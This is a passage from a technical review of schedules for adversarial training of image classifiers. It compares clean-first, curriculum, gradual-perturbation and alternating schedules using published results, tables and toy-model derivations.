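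The evidence therefore suggests that batch normalisation causes much of the problem, but there is no agreement on which part of it is responsible. The cause matters for transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and usually rely on layer normalisation. Layer normalisation computes its mean and variance from the features of a single patch, so a clean image cannot alter the statistics of an adversarial one. Mixed batches should therefore be safe in a transformer if pooled statistics cause the collapse, but the conflict should persist if the tasks compete for parameters.

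All the networks in these experiments are convolutional, so they don't directly show how mixing affects vision transformers, and the closest evidence is conflicting. Xie and Yuille's network with group normalisation stayed robust under 2,000 attack steps after training on fully mixed clean and adversarial examples, whereas instance normalisation gave Wang and colleagues only a small improvement. A direct test would train the same vision transformer with several proportions of adversarial examples, including 100%, and compare the resulting models' accuracy on clean images and under an attack long enough for accuracy to stop falling.

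## Training on clean data first, then on adversarial examples

A clean-first schedule avoids the interference between clean and adversarial images in a mixed batch by changing from one to the other at the switch point $S$. Its main attraction is lower cost. If a clean epoch takes a fraction $r$ of the time of an adversarial one, switching at epoch $S$ in a run of $T$ epochs saves this fraction of the time for full adversarial training:

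$$\frac{S}{T}(1-r)$$

Gupta, Dube and Verma proposed delayed adversarial training in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*. They trained a WideResNet-28x10, a large convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 155 epochs, which took 2.2 hours with clean images and 14.7 hours with ten-step PGD. The ratio of these times, $r$, is about 0.15, so switching from clean to adversarial training halfway through saves just over 42% of the time needed for adversarial training throughout.

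### Delayed adversarial training

Gupta and colleagues first examined what adversarial examples from early epochs contribute. They trained a network on PGD examples at 8/255 from the start, then attacked the test images using the network's parameters from earlier epochs and tested the finished model on the results. The finished model labelled the examples from early epochs about as accurately as clean images. Examples from later epochs fooled it more often, with a sharp increase at the first learning-rate drop, after which the parameters changed little. A ResNet-50 showed the same pattern. The researchers concluded that early adversarial examples add little robustness, although they take as much computation to generate as later ones.

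The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Adversarial examples are usually weaker against networks other than the one used to compute them. When the researchers attacked a finished model with examples computed on a separate, ordinary network, its accuracy was 86.7%, close to its 87.9% on clean images. A direct attack reduced it to 49.7%. An example that is hard for the network during training can therefore be easy for a later version of it. A better test is to replace the early adversarial examples with clean images and measure the final model.

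The basic algorithm trains the network on clean batches through epoch $S$, which is chosen in advance. After that, it replaces every batch with PGD examples computed from the current parameters. The rest of the training procedure stays the same.

A second version of the algorithm chooses $S$ automatically. After each clean epoch $i$, the program compares the training loss $L_i$ with the average over the previous $W$ epochs. It switches once the two differ by no more than $D$ per cent:

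$$\left|L_i-\bar L_i\right|\le \frac{D}{100}\,\bar L_i,\qquad \bar L_i=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{j=1}^{W}L_{i-j}$$

Here is the rule applied to an invented series of losses, with $W=3$ and $D=5$:

| Epoch | Training loss | Average of the previous three | Difference | Switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 0.75 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.083 | 44.6% | no |
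| 4 | 0.52 | 0.783 | 33.6% | no |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.623 | 23.0% | no |
| 6 | 0.46 | 0.533 | 13.8% | no |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.487 | 7.5% | no |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.463 | 2.9% | yes |

The program sets $S=8$, and adversarial training starts with epoch 9.

If the loss falls steadily by $q$ per cent per epoch, the previous $W$ values are on average about $q(W+1)/2$ per cent above the current one. The switch therefore comes when $q$ drops below roughly $2D/(W+1)$, which is 2.5% per epoch in this example. With a nine-epoch window and the same $D$, the threshold would be 1% per epoch, so the switch would come later. The rule replaces one setting with two, and Gupta and colleagues had to tune both by experiment. It also has no safeguard against a late switch. If the loss has not levelled off before the learning rate is lowered, the lower rate makes the loss fall again and delays the switch further.

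### Results of delayed adversarial training

Each cell in this table gives the result for full adversarial training, then for the delayed version. The early-stopping runs ended after the first learning-rate drop, once the clean test loss was within 5% of its average over the previous five epochs.

| Data and network | Length of run | Hours | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
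| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28x10 | 155 epochs | 14.7 → 7.8 | 86.8% → 87.9% | 48.5% → 49.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28x10 | early stopping | 10.9 → 4.1 | 87.1% → 87.9% | 49.2% → 53.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 155 epochs | 6.8 → 3.7 | 75.2% → 74.4% | 41.0% → 41.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | early stopping | 5.0 → 1.8 | 73.2% → 72.2% | 42.3% → 41.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 155 epochs | 2.5 → 1.6 | 73.8% → 72.8% | 37.0% → 40.4% |
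| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | early stopping | 1.9 → 0.9 | 71.0% → 69.9% | 40.6% → 41.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 155 epochs | 6.9 → 4.0 | 44.2% → 46.6% | 15.2% → 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 155 epochs | 2.6 → 1.4 | 44.7% → 46.7% | 14.2% → 14.2% |

Training on clean data first consistently saved time, cutting full-length runs by 36% to 47%. Judging from its training hours, the WideResNet switched to adversarial examples at about epoch 86, shortly before the first learning-rate drop at epoch 100. The gains in accuracy were less consistent. On CIFAR-10, both smaller networks lost about a percentage point of clean accuracy, and the ResNet-50 with early stopping had slightly lower clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by at least two points while robust accuracy did not change.

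The largest improvement, 4.4 points of robust accuracy for the WideResNet with early stopping, is somewhat uncertain because the researchers used the test set to decide when to stop. Their baselines also look weak. The ResNet-18 trained adversarially throughout had 73.8% clean accuracy and 37.0% under ten-step PGD, compared with 82.92% and 51.81% for the ResNet-18 in *Robust Alignment*, though the training set-ups differ. The schedule may not improve a stronger baseline.

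Gupta and colleagues also varied the test attack. The first two attack columns below keep the training limit of 8/255 and use more steps, and the other two use ten steps with limits not used in training.

| Data and network, 155 epochs | 20 steps, 8/255 | 100 steps, 8/255 | 10 steps, 4/255 | 10 steps, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28x10 | 46.8% → 47.9% | 46.5% → 47.4% | 69.1% → 71.1% | 35.7% → 35.5% |
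| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 39.7% → 40.0% | 39.4% → 39.9% | 58.8% → 58.5% | 28.1% → 28.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 35.4% → 39.1% | 35.0% → 38.8% | 55.4% → 57.3% | 24.9% → 27.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 14.6% → 14.5% | 14.2% → 14.3% | 25.7% → 26.4% | 9.8% → 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 13.6% → 13.5% | 13.1% → 13.1% | 25.3% → 26.4% | 8.7% → 8.7% |

Full and delayed adversarial training give nearly equal results, except with the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is the exception among the data sets, and the delay saved only 13.6% of the training time there. Both models trained with a perturbation limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their accuracy at that limit was similar, at 91.4% and 91.9%. At a limit of 0.36, accuracy fell to 13.4% for the fully adversarial model and 62.2% for the delayed one.

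All of these attacks use PGD, and Gupta and colleagues did not test their models with AutoAttack. This omission matters less here than for mixed batches, because the run ends with ordinary adversarial training and accuracy barely changed between 20 and 100 PGD steps. Still, it is hard to know without more varied attacks whether the delayed MNIST model resists larger changes to its input or only makes the changes that fool it harder for PGD to find.

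Other checks support the main result. Accuracy was similar across several random starting points. In a run about half as long, delaying adversarial training cut training time from 9.5 to 6.8 hours and raised robust accuracy by almost two points.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, return to the same schedule and report savings of 8% to 25% with similar or better robustness and higher clean accuracy. They also offer a theoretical explanation, based on an upper bound on the final model's expected adversarial loss:

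$$R_{\text{final}}\;\le\;\frac{\ell_1+\dots+\ell_T}{T}\;+\;L\,\frac{d_1+\dots+d_{T-1}}{T}\;+\;c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The first term is the average of the training losses $\ell_t$ over $T$ rounds. The second term adds up the changes in the training data from one round to the next. Here $d_t$ is the smallest average distance the examples of round $t$ would have to move to become those of round $t+1$, and $L$ limits how fast the loss can change with the input. The last term, in which $c$ is a constant, shrinks as the number of examples $n$ grows. The bound holds with probability $1-\delta$.

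The derivation assumes that the final loss is no larger than the average loss over all rounds. Clean-first training can easily violate this, because its easy early rounds lower the average. For example, if the loss averages 0.3 over five clean rounds and 1.5 over five adversarial rounds, the overall average is 0.9, so a final loss of 1.2 violates the assumption. The distance term doesn't favor a gradual change either, because by the triangle inequality, many small steps from clean to adversarial data add up to at least the distance of a single jump. The case for clean-first training therefore depends on the experiments.

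### Switching after the learning rate has dropped

Gupta and colleagues compared switch points and found that models did worse on both clean and adversarial test images when the switch came late, after a learning-rate drop. They explain that the drop is meant to make the parameters settle, which then prevents the model from adapting to adversarial examples. They therefore advise against training a model fully on clean data before switching.

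Switching to adversarial training after the learning rate drops restricts how much that phase can change the model. The WideResNet's learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold after each of epochs 100, 105 and 150. The sum of the learning rates over all adversarial epochs roughly measures how far training can still move the parameters. With a switch at epoch 86, the sum is about 1.50, nearly all of it from before the first drop. With a switch after epoch 105, it is about 0.046, or 33 times smaller, even though 50 epochs remain.

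Yet Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, did what Gupta and colleagues advised against. They trained a WideResNet-28x10 on clean CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs, including three learning-rate drops, and then on PGD examples for only ten epochs. The second phase used a new optimiser, Adam, and a new "slow start, fast decay" learning-rate schedule, in which the rate starts low, rises over the first few epochs and then falls quickly. The low start is meant to preserve what the network has learned from clean images, and the fast decay is meant to leave little time for robust overfitting.

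The fine-tuned model had 88.15% clean accuracy and 51.7% under 20-step PGD at 8/255. For comparison, Jeddi and colleagues list 87.25% and 45.84% for full PGD training of a slightly deeper network. The results on other data were mixed:

| Data and test limit | Method | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | full PGD training | 62% | 20.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | fine-tuning at 8/255 | 68.15% | 23.29% |
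| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | fine-tuning at 10/255 | 66.57% | 25.12% |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | full PGD training | 68.0% | 45.0% |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | fine-tuning | 69.5% | 43.0% |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | fine-tuning after clean training on far more data | 74.5% | 50.5% |

The practical benefit is clearest in the last row, where the ResNet-50 had already trained on a billion-scale image collection. Repeating that training with PGD would take an enormous amount of compute. On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 images to the clean phase also raised PGD accuracy from 51.7% to 52.8%.

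The claimed eight- to tenfold reduction in training time applies only if the clean model already exists. On CIFAR-100, Jeddi and colleagues list 486 minutes for their method, about 750 for clean training of the same network and about 5,000 for full PGD training. The 486 minutes evidently exclude clean training, which takes longer than that on its own. With both phases included, the reduction is about fourfold. The evaluation is also narrow, because all the robust accuracies come from 20-step PGD.

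The learning rate could explain why these results differ from those of Gupta and colleagues. A late switch leaves the old, very small rate in place, whereas Jeddi and colleagues raise it again for the adversarial phase. Gupta and colleagues reset the optimiser and its learning rate at the switch only on MNIST. The evidence suggests that a fully trained clean model is a usable starting point if the adversarial phase has its own learning-rate schedule. Neither group tested this directly by fine-tuning the same clean model with and without the new schedule.

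Adversarial fine-tuning can reduce clean accuracy even when it starts from a usable model. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) studies networks that find the place shown in a photograph, scored by how often the top match is correct. After three epochs of plain adversarial fine-tuning, two of these networks had already lost 9.5 and 6.9 points on clean photographs. No later checkpoint of either network came within five points of its original clean score. The paper's own method, which modifies the training objective, reached robust scores of 47.3% and 55.3% while losing less than five points on clean photographs. Plain fine-tuning eventually reached 56.1% and 58.3%, but it overtook the paper's method only after losing more than 13 points on clean photographs.

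### Curricula based on attack steps

Another way to protect the clean model is to make the adversarial examples harder in stages. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) divides training into lessons. In lesson $l$ the attack takes $l$ steps, so lesson 0 is clean training. After each epoch, the program measures accuracy on a validation set, counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack from zero to $l$ steps. If this accuracy has not improved for ten epochs, the program restores the best parameters and begins the next lesson.

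This curriculum is less gradual than it sounds, because it goes straight from clean images to full-size changes, and later lessons only refine the search for them. An attack with $k$ steps moves each pixel value by $\epsilon/k$ per step, so the single step in lesson 1 already covers the full limit $\epsilon$.

The basic version saved time but did not make the model more robust. As the attack grew stronger, the model lost accuracy on examples from weaker attacks. Cai and colleagues therefore filled each batch with equal numbers of examples from all lessons so far. The clean share shrinks with each lesson, to one eighth in lesson 7, but training never switches completely to adversarial examples.

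"Curriculum Adversarial Training" (2018) reported an increase in worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 46.18% to 69.27%, but this figure is doubtful. The method also rounds every pixel to four bits at test time, and rounding gives an attacker no useful gradient, which is a common source of gradient masking. The figure would also put a 2018 model within five points of the RobustBench leader of April 2026. In preliminary tests, Wang, Liu and colleagues found that the curriculum often gave higher clean accuracy than PGD training but was not consistently more robust.

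*On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2021; first presented in 2019) proposes measuring attack strength by the first-order stationary condition (FOSC) instead of the number of steps. More steps don't always make an attack stronger. If the signs of the gradient never change during the search, one step of size $\epsilon$ and seven steps of size $\epsilon/7$ end at the same image. FOSC measures how close the search has come to a point where the gradient offers no further increase in loss within the perturbation limit, and it is zero when the search reaches such a point. Examples that are well optimised by this measure are essential late in training, but early on they are unnecessary and can even reduce robustness. This supports a clean or weak start more directly than the experiment with saved parameters, because it concerns the effect of early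 examples on the final model.

Someone still has to decide how FOSC should change during training. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) criticises both curricula for needing a schedule and proposes an attack that stops early, near the decision boundary. Reaching the boundary takes more steps as the model improves, so the difficulty rises without a schedule. The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) objects that this approach, like the step-based curriculum, lacks a quantitative criterion for attack strength.

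### Gradual growth of the perturbation limit

The perturbation limit is easier to control than attack strength. It can start at zero, which amounts to clean training, and rise to the target. In *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation*, Ye, Kannan and Prasanna (2024) tested several such schedules on CIFAR-10 with labels for only 4,000 images. A model trained on clean images supplied provisional labels for the rest. Training lasted 100 epochs, and the loss always included a term for clean images. The table gives averages over three runs, all of which also used the researchers' technique of moving some adversarial examples back towards the clean image.

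| Perturbation limit during training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 throughout | 82.78% | 56.02% | 50.90% |
| rises from 0 to 8/255 by epoch 50 | 83.71% | 56.36% | 50.70% |
| rises from 0 to 8/255 by epoch 60 | 83.85% | 56.34% | 50.52% |
| rises from 0 to 8/255 by epoch 70 | 84.52% | 56.38% | 50.51% |
| rises to 10/255 by epoch 70, then 8/255 | 83.31% | 56.72% | 51.21% |
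| rises to 12/255 by epoch 70, then 8/255 | 82.42% | 56.76% | 51.41% |

A slower rise improved clean accuracy by up to 1.7 points. PGD accuracy also increased slightly, but AutoAttack accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.4 points, which is about the size of the variation between runs. Testing with PGD alone would have missed this drop. With a different training objective, a linear rise improved clean accuracy by 1.1 points and left AutoAttack accuracy almost unchanged.

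Temporarily exceeding the target perturbation limit reversed the small loss in AutoAttack accuracy but lowered clean accuracy somewhat. Staying above the limit for longer lowers clean accuracy more. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) tests two variants of adversarial training, each with and without an increase to 10/255 after the first learning-rate drop. In both variants, the increase raised AutoAttack accuracy at the end of training by about 0.4 points but lowered clean accuracy by more than three points.

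### Fine-tuning models that are not robust

The change from clean to adversarial data has much larger effects when a pretrained network has to learn a new task and become robust at the same time. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six publicly available non-robust networks, including both convolutional networks and transformers. They trained each for 50 epochs on five data sets: aircraft variants, car models, bird species, dog breeds and the varied objects of Caltech256. The training attack was seven steps of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

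With a constant limit, many of these networks hardly learned the new task. At 4/255, one transformer, Swin, began to improve at about epoch 10 on Caltech256, epoch 25 on cars and after epoch 30 on aircraft. The longer the delay, the lower the final accuracy. Ngnawé and colleagues therefore began with clean images and raised the limit in a straight line:

$$\epsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \epsilon_g\,\dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[6pt] \epsilon_g & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

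Here $\epsilon_g$ is the target limit, and they used $T_1=12$ and $T_2=37$. With these values, a target of 4/255 gives a limit of 1.6/255 at epoch 22.

They judged the models by clean accuracy, by accuracy under ten-step APGD at the target limit, and by a new measure called expected robustness, which averages accuracy over all limits from zero to the target:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\epsilon_g]}=\frac{1}{\epsilon_g}\int_0^{\epsilon_g}\mathrm{Acc}_\epsilon\,d\epsilon$$

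A model scores 60% if its accuracy falls linearly from 80% on clean images to 40% at the target. The table shows averages over the six networks, first for the constant limit and then for the schedule.

| Data set | Clean, 4/255 | APGD, 4/255 | Expected robustness, 4/255 | Clean, 8/255 | APGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 6.4% → 69.2% | 3.5% → 29.8% | 4.7% → 49.7% | 2.6% → 64.8% | 1.8% → 20.5% |
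| Cars | 25.7% → 82.4% | 14.2% → 45.3% | 20.0% → 65.3% | 4.7% → 77.3% | 2.5% → 28.5% |
| Birds | 47.2% → 77.4% | 23.6% → 34.6% | 35.1% → 56.6% | 19.5% → 70.2% | 5.3% → 17.4% |
| Dogs | 46.0% → 70.8% | 18.8% → 21.5% | 32.0% → 45.6% | 20.0% → 59.0% | 5.7% → 8.6% |
| Caltech256 | 65.4% → 81.0% | 43.0% → 48.9% | 54.3% → 65.7% | 50.4% → 75.5% | 25.7% → 33.6% |

The schedule improved clean accuracy and expected robustness in all 30 combinations of network and data set, at both limits. A constant limit gave higher accuracy at the target limit in 9 combinations at 4/255 and 2 at 8/255. Expected robustness can rise despite such a loss because it includes accuracy on clean and slightly altered images. For Swin on dogs at 4/255, the schedule raised expected robustness from 44.2% to 48.5% but lowered accuracy at the target limit from 26.9% to 24.3%. The researchers also ran AutoAttack on Swin for aircraft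 and cars, and the scheduled models' accuracy was at most 1.2 points lower than under APGD.

Their test of different values for $T_1$ and $T_2$, which used Swin on the car data, contains the most direct comparison of abrupt and gradual switches. When $T_1=T_2$, the limit jumps straight from zero to the target.

| $T_1$ | $T_2$ | Clean, 4/255 | APGD, 4/255 | Clean, 8/255 | APGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
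| 0 | 0 | 60.2% | 31.9% | 6.5% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 5 | 64.2% | 29.5% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% | 74.8% | 26.0% |
| 12 | 12 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 12 | 30 | 83.0% | 47.3% | 78.1% | 26.6% |
| 12 | 37 | 84.7% | 43.2% | 78.0% | 23.5% |
| 25 | 25 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 25 | 37 | 84.0% | 39.5% | 78.4% | 21.0% |
| 25 | 50 | 84.3% | 24.8% | 81.0% | 12.1% |

When training switched abruptly to adversarial examples at epoch 12 or 25, accuracy fell almost to the 0.5% expected from guessing among 196 classes and never recovered. Raising the perturbation limit gradually from the same epochs worked. Small differences in the table mean little, because it lists a clean accuracy of 6.5% for the model trained with a constant limit of 8/255, while the paper elsewhere reports 13.2% for the same model.

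The learning rate followed a smooth cosine curve and was still substantial at epoch 12, so a rate that was too low cannot explain this collapse. A likelier explanation is that large updates lowered the loss by making the outputs nearly uniform, which erased what the classifier had learned. A classifier that gives all 196 classes equal probability has a cross-entropy loss of $\ln 196\approx5.3$ on every image, attacked or not. A clean-trained classifier can have a higher loss under attack, such as 6.9 if it gives the correct class a probability of 0.001. Raising the limit slowly keeps the loss below 5.3 while the model adapts. Jeddi and colleagues' slow start may work similarly, by limiting the size of the first updates instead of the size of the perturbations. Ngnawé and colleagues tuned the learning rate only for the constant limit, so a slow start might also have rescued their abrupt switches.

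A gradual schedule does not make up for a non-robust starting model. With the schedule, a non-robust ConvNeXt convolutional network reached 78.4% clean and 38.0% robust accuracy on aircraft images at a perturbation limit of 4/255. A version that was already robust before fine-tuning reached 78.3% and 62.0% with a constant limit. Using the schedule on the robust version instead raised clean accuracy by 1.9 points but lowered robust accuracy by 12.3 points.

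### Choosing the switch point

For a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the results favour switching to adversarial examples late in the high-learning-rate phase. Gupta and colleagues found that switching at points before the first drop in learning rate produced a WideResNet at least as good as full adversarial training did, so switching earlier in that phase mainly wastes computing time. Switching after that drop makes sense when a good clean model already exists, provided that the learning rate is raised again.

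A gradual switch is the safer choice for fine-tuning a non-robust model on a difficult new task, but it saves less time. PGD takes as long at a limit of 1/255 as at 8/255, so only the epochs with a limit of zero save time. With $T_1=12$, 50 total epochs and a seven-step attack, the saving is at most about 21%.

Training curves help identify a bad choice if they show both clean and robust accuracy on validation images. A sudden rise in training loss at the switch is normal. In Gupta and colleagues' runs, the loss rose almost vertically and then fell, while robust accuracy climbed from near zero within a few epochs. If robust accuracy climbs slowly and levels off below that of full adversarial training, the learning rate was probably too low by the time of the switch. If clean and robust accuracy both fall to chance and stay there, the change was too abrupt, and raising the limit more slowly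 or lowering the initial learning rate may help.

With a gradual schedule, high clean accuracy and poor robust accuracy at the end of training suggest that the limit reached its target too late. The run with $T_1=25$ and $T_2=50$, for example, reached 84.3% clean accuracy but only 24.8% robust accuracy at 4/255. If clean validation accuracy instead stays near chance for many epochs from the start of fine-tuning, the adversarial examples came too early or were too strong. An automatic scheduler by Ngnawé and colleagues waits until clean validation accuracy has varied by no more than 2% for five epochs, then raises the limit steadily until the end of training. On the three data sets where they tried it, clean accuracy was within about two points of the hand-set schedule, but robust accuracy was 2 to 7 points lower, probably because the limit reached its full value only at the end.

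## Alternating clean and adversarial epochs or blocks

An alternating schedule trains the model on clean images for one block, on adversarial images for the next, and so on to the end of the run, whereas a clean-first schedule switches only once. If each block is a single update, the schedule resembles mixing, except that each batch contains only one kind of image. If each block is half the run, it becomes a clean-first or clean-last schedule.

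### The procedure

An alternating schedule has three settings: the block length $B$, counted in updates; the numbers of clean blocks $C$ and adversarial blocks $A$ in each cycle; and whether clean or adversarial data comes last.

```
choose B, C, A and the last kind

if the last kind is adversarial:
    cycle = C clean blocks, then A adversarial blocks
else:
    cycle = A adversarial blocks, then C clean blocks

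repeat for a whole number of cycles:
    for each block in the cycle:
        repeat B times:
            take the next batch (x, y)
            if the block is adversarial:
                x = PGD(x, y, current parameters)
            update the parameters on (x, y)

re-estimate the batch normalisation statistics on chosen data
```

For whole CIFAR-10 epochs at a batch size of 128, $B$ is 391. The learning rate follows its own schedule throughout, so an early block changes the parameters much more than a late one.

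The amount of computation depends on the ratio of clean to adversarial blocks but not on their length. With a ten-step attack, using equal numbers of each saves 45% of the computation of fully adversarial training, the same as replacing half of the adversarial images in every batch with clean ones. Using two clean blocks for each adversarial one saves 61%.

Every adversarial block begins with an abrupt switch to full-strength attacks. In experiments by Ngnawé and colleagues, such a switch reduced some fine-tuned networks to chance accuracy. Long blocks at a high learning rate therefore carry a similar risk.

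### Two quadratic losses

The earlier toy model, with its clean optimum at $\theta=0$ and its adversarial optimum at $\theta=1$, has an exact solution for every block length. The two losses are

$$L_c(\theta)=\tfrac12\theta^2,\qquad L_a(\theta)=\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$$

At a learning rate of 0.1, each update closes a tenth of the distance to the current target, so $n$ updates leave a fraction $r=0.9^n$ of that distance. Let $\theta_c$ be the value at the end of a clean block and $\theta_a$ the value at the end of an adversarial block. Once the cycle repeats itself, the two values satisfy

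$$\theta_c=r\,\theta_a,\qquad 1-\theta_a=r\,(1-\theta_c)$$

and the solution is

$$\theta_c=\frac{r}{1+r},\qquad \theta_a=\frac{1}{1+r}$$

The same formulas hold for other learning rates $\alpha$, with $r=(1-\alpha)^n$.

| Learning rate | Updates per block | $r$ | After a clean block | After an adversarial block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.474 | 0.526 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.349 | 0.259 | 0.741 |
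| 0.1 | 391 | about $10^{-18}$ | practically 0 | practically 1 |
| 0.001 | 391 | 0.676 | 0.403 | 0.597 |

With one update per block, the parameter stays close to 0.5, as it would with evenly mixed batches. If each block is a whole epoch and the learning rate is 0.1, each block erases the effect of the previous one, so a run that ends on an adversarial epoch gives the same result as adversarial training alone.

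With one-epoch blocks, lowering the learning rate to 0.001 narrows the swing of $\theta$ to between about 0.40 and 0.60 after a few cycles. If the rate drops when $\theta$ is at 1, each pair of epochs removes a little over half of the remaining distance to the new cycle, so about 2% of it is left after ten epochs. A run that alternates epochs to the end can therefore finish near the mixed solution if the low-rate phase is long enough, whereas a clean-first run cannot, because its last phase moves $\theta$ in only one direction.

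Changing the ratio of clean to adversarial blocks shifts the range over which $\theta$ cycles. With two clean epochs for each adversarial one and a learning rate of 0.001, $\theta$ moves between about 0.21 and 0.47. If each block is a single update and the ratio is the same, $\theta$ stays between 0.30 and 0.37, around the value of 1/3 that a constant adversarial share of one third would give.

If clean and adversarial training get equal time, the midpoint of the cycle is 0.5 for every block length, so averaging the two end points would give the mixed solution in this model.

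### Limits of the toy model

The toy model forces a compromise, because no value of $\theta$ is best for both losses. A network has millions of parameters, and some settings of them may suit both. With two parameters $a$ and $b$, suppose the losses are

$$L_c=\tfrac12a^2,\qquad L_a=\tfrac12(a+b-1)^2$$

The clean loss is zero on the line $a=0$ and the adversarial loss is zero on the line $a+b=1$, and these lines cross at $(0,1)$. If training starts at $(0,0)$ and each block runs until its own loss is zero, the parameters move to $(0.5,0.5)$, then $(0,0.5)$, $(0.25,0.75)$ and $(0,0.75)$. Every cycle halves the distance to the crossing point. In this example, even very long blocks do not fully undo each other's progress, and the oscillation dies out even if the learning rate is never lowered.

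In *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) study Reptile, a method for finding initial parameters from which a network can learn new tasks quickly. They make the same argument for two curved sets of solutions. Moving alternately towards the two sets leads to the point with the smallest average squared distance from both. They call this argument informal, and it deserves much less weight than their algebra.

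A network whose adversarial loss is near zero on the training images must also have a clean loss near zero on them, because the clean loss never exceeds the worst-case loss. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* cites two earlier studies in which large enough networks reached almost 0% adversarial training error. The one-parameter model violates the inequality, since at $\theta=1$ its adversarial loss is 0 and its clean loss is 0.5. Adding 0.5 to the adversarial loss restores the inequality for $\theta$ between 0 and 1 without changing any gradient. The model then describes a network that cannot reach a low adversarial loss, perhaps because it is too small. Both cases concern only the training images, and a network that fits every adversarial training image can still be much less robust on test images.

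The toy model also simplifies by giving the clean and adversarial losses equal curvature. "On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training" measured the largest curvatures of the loss around trained networks on CIFAR-10 and found that they increased with the perturbation limit. If the adversarial loss in the toy model has twice the curvature of the clean loss, single-update blocks at a learning rate of 0.1 keep $\theta$ between 0.64 and 0.71, closer to the adversarial optimum. A mixed batch shifts $\theta$ in the same direction, to 0.67.

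In practice, adversarial blocks may also never converge. In the same CIFAR-10 measurements, the gradient was almost zero in the last 2,000 updates of clean training but remained substantial in adversarial training, especially with larger perturbation limits. One reason is that a slight change in the parameters can abruptly change the worst-case image, and therefore the gradient.

### How short blocks favour agreement between gradients

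In the one-parameter model, very short blocks are nearly equivalent to mixing. For more general losses there is a small difference, which appears in the second-order terms of two successive updates. Let $g_c$ and $g_a$ be the gradients of the two losses at the starting parameters, and let $H_c$ and $H_a$ be their matrices of second derivatives. A clean step with learning rate $\alpha$ moves the parameters to $\theta-\alpha g_c$. The adversarial gradient there is approximately

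$$\nabla L_a(\theta-\alpha g_c)\approx g_a-\alpha H_a g_c$$

so the total movement after both steps is

$$-\alpha(g_c+g_a)+\alpha^2H_ag_c$$

In the reverse order, the last term is $\alpha^2H_cg_a$. The average over both orders is

$$-\alpha(g_c+g_a)+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\big(H_ag_c+H_cg_a\big)=-\alpha(g_c+g_a)+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\nabla(g_c\cdot g_a)$$

by the product rule. The first term reduces the sum of the losses. The second moves the parameters in the direction that increases the inner product $g_c\cdot g_a$. A small clean step changes the adversarial loss by about $-\alpha\,g_c\cdot g_a$, so a positive inner product means that training on clean images also reduces the adversarial loss, and vice versa.

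Nichol and colleagues derived this expansion for successive batches from one task. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) adapts it to batches from different domains, which is closer to the clean and adversarial case. According to its proof, averaging over orders is possible only because each step draws its domain at random. A strict clean-then-adversarial sequence does not meet this condition, but choosing the order of each pair at random, with equal probability, does.

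Mixed batches also produce second-order terms, so the fair comparison is with two mixed updates at the same learning rate, each giving the losses equal weight. Together they move the parameters by the same first-order amount, plus

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{8}\nabla\lVert g_c+g_a\rVert^2$$

Subtracting this from the second-order term for alternation leaves

$$-\frac{\alpha^2}{8}\nabla\lVert g_c-g_a\rVert^2$$

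Compared with mixing, alternating single updates pushes the parameters slightly towards values where the two gradients are alike. In the one-parameter toy model, the gradients always differ by 1, so this push is zero and alternating gives the same result as mixing on average.

The effect probably matters little in practice. Its size relative to the main movement is proportional to the learning rate, so it becomes a hundred times weaker when the rate falls from 0.1 to 0.001. Nichol and colleagues also warn that the expansion holds only if the learning rate times the number of steps is small. This product is 0.2 for two single updates at a rate of 0.1, but 78 for a clean epoch and an adversarial epoch at the same rate. The derivation therefore applies to very short blocks but not to whole epochs at a normal learning rate. It also assumes smooth losses, but the adversarial gradient has jumps.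 The evidence that Reptile works comes from learning new tasks with few examples, so it does not show that alternation makes clean and adversarial gradients agree.

### Batch normalisation under alternation

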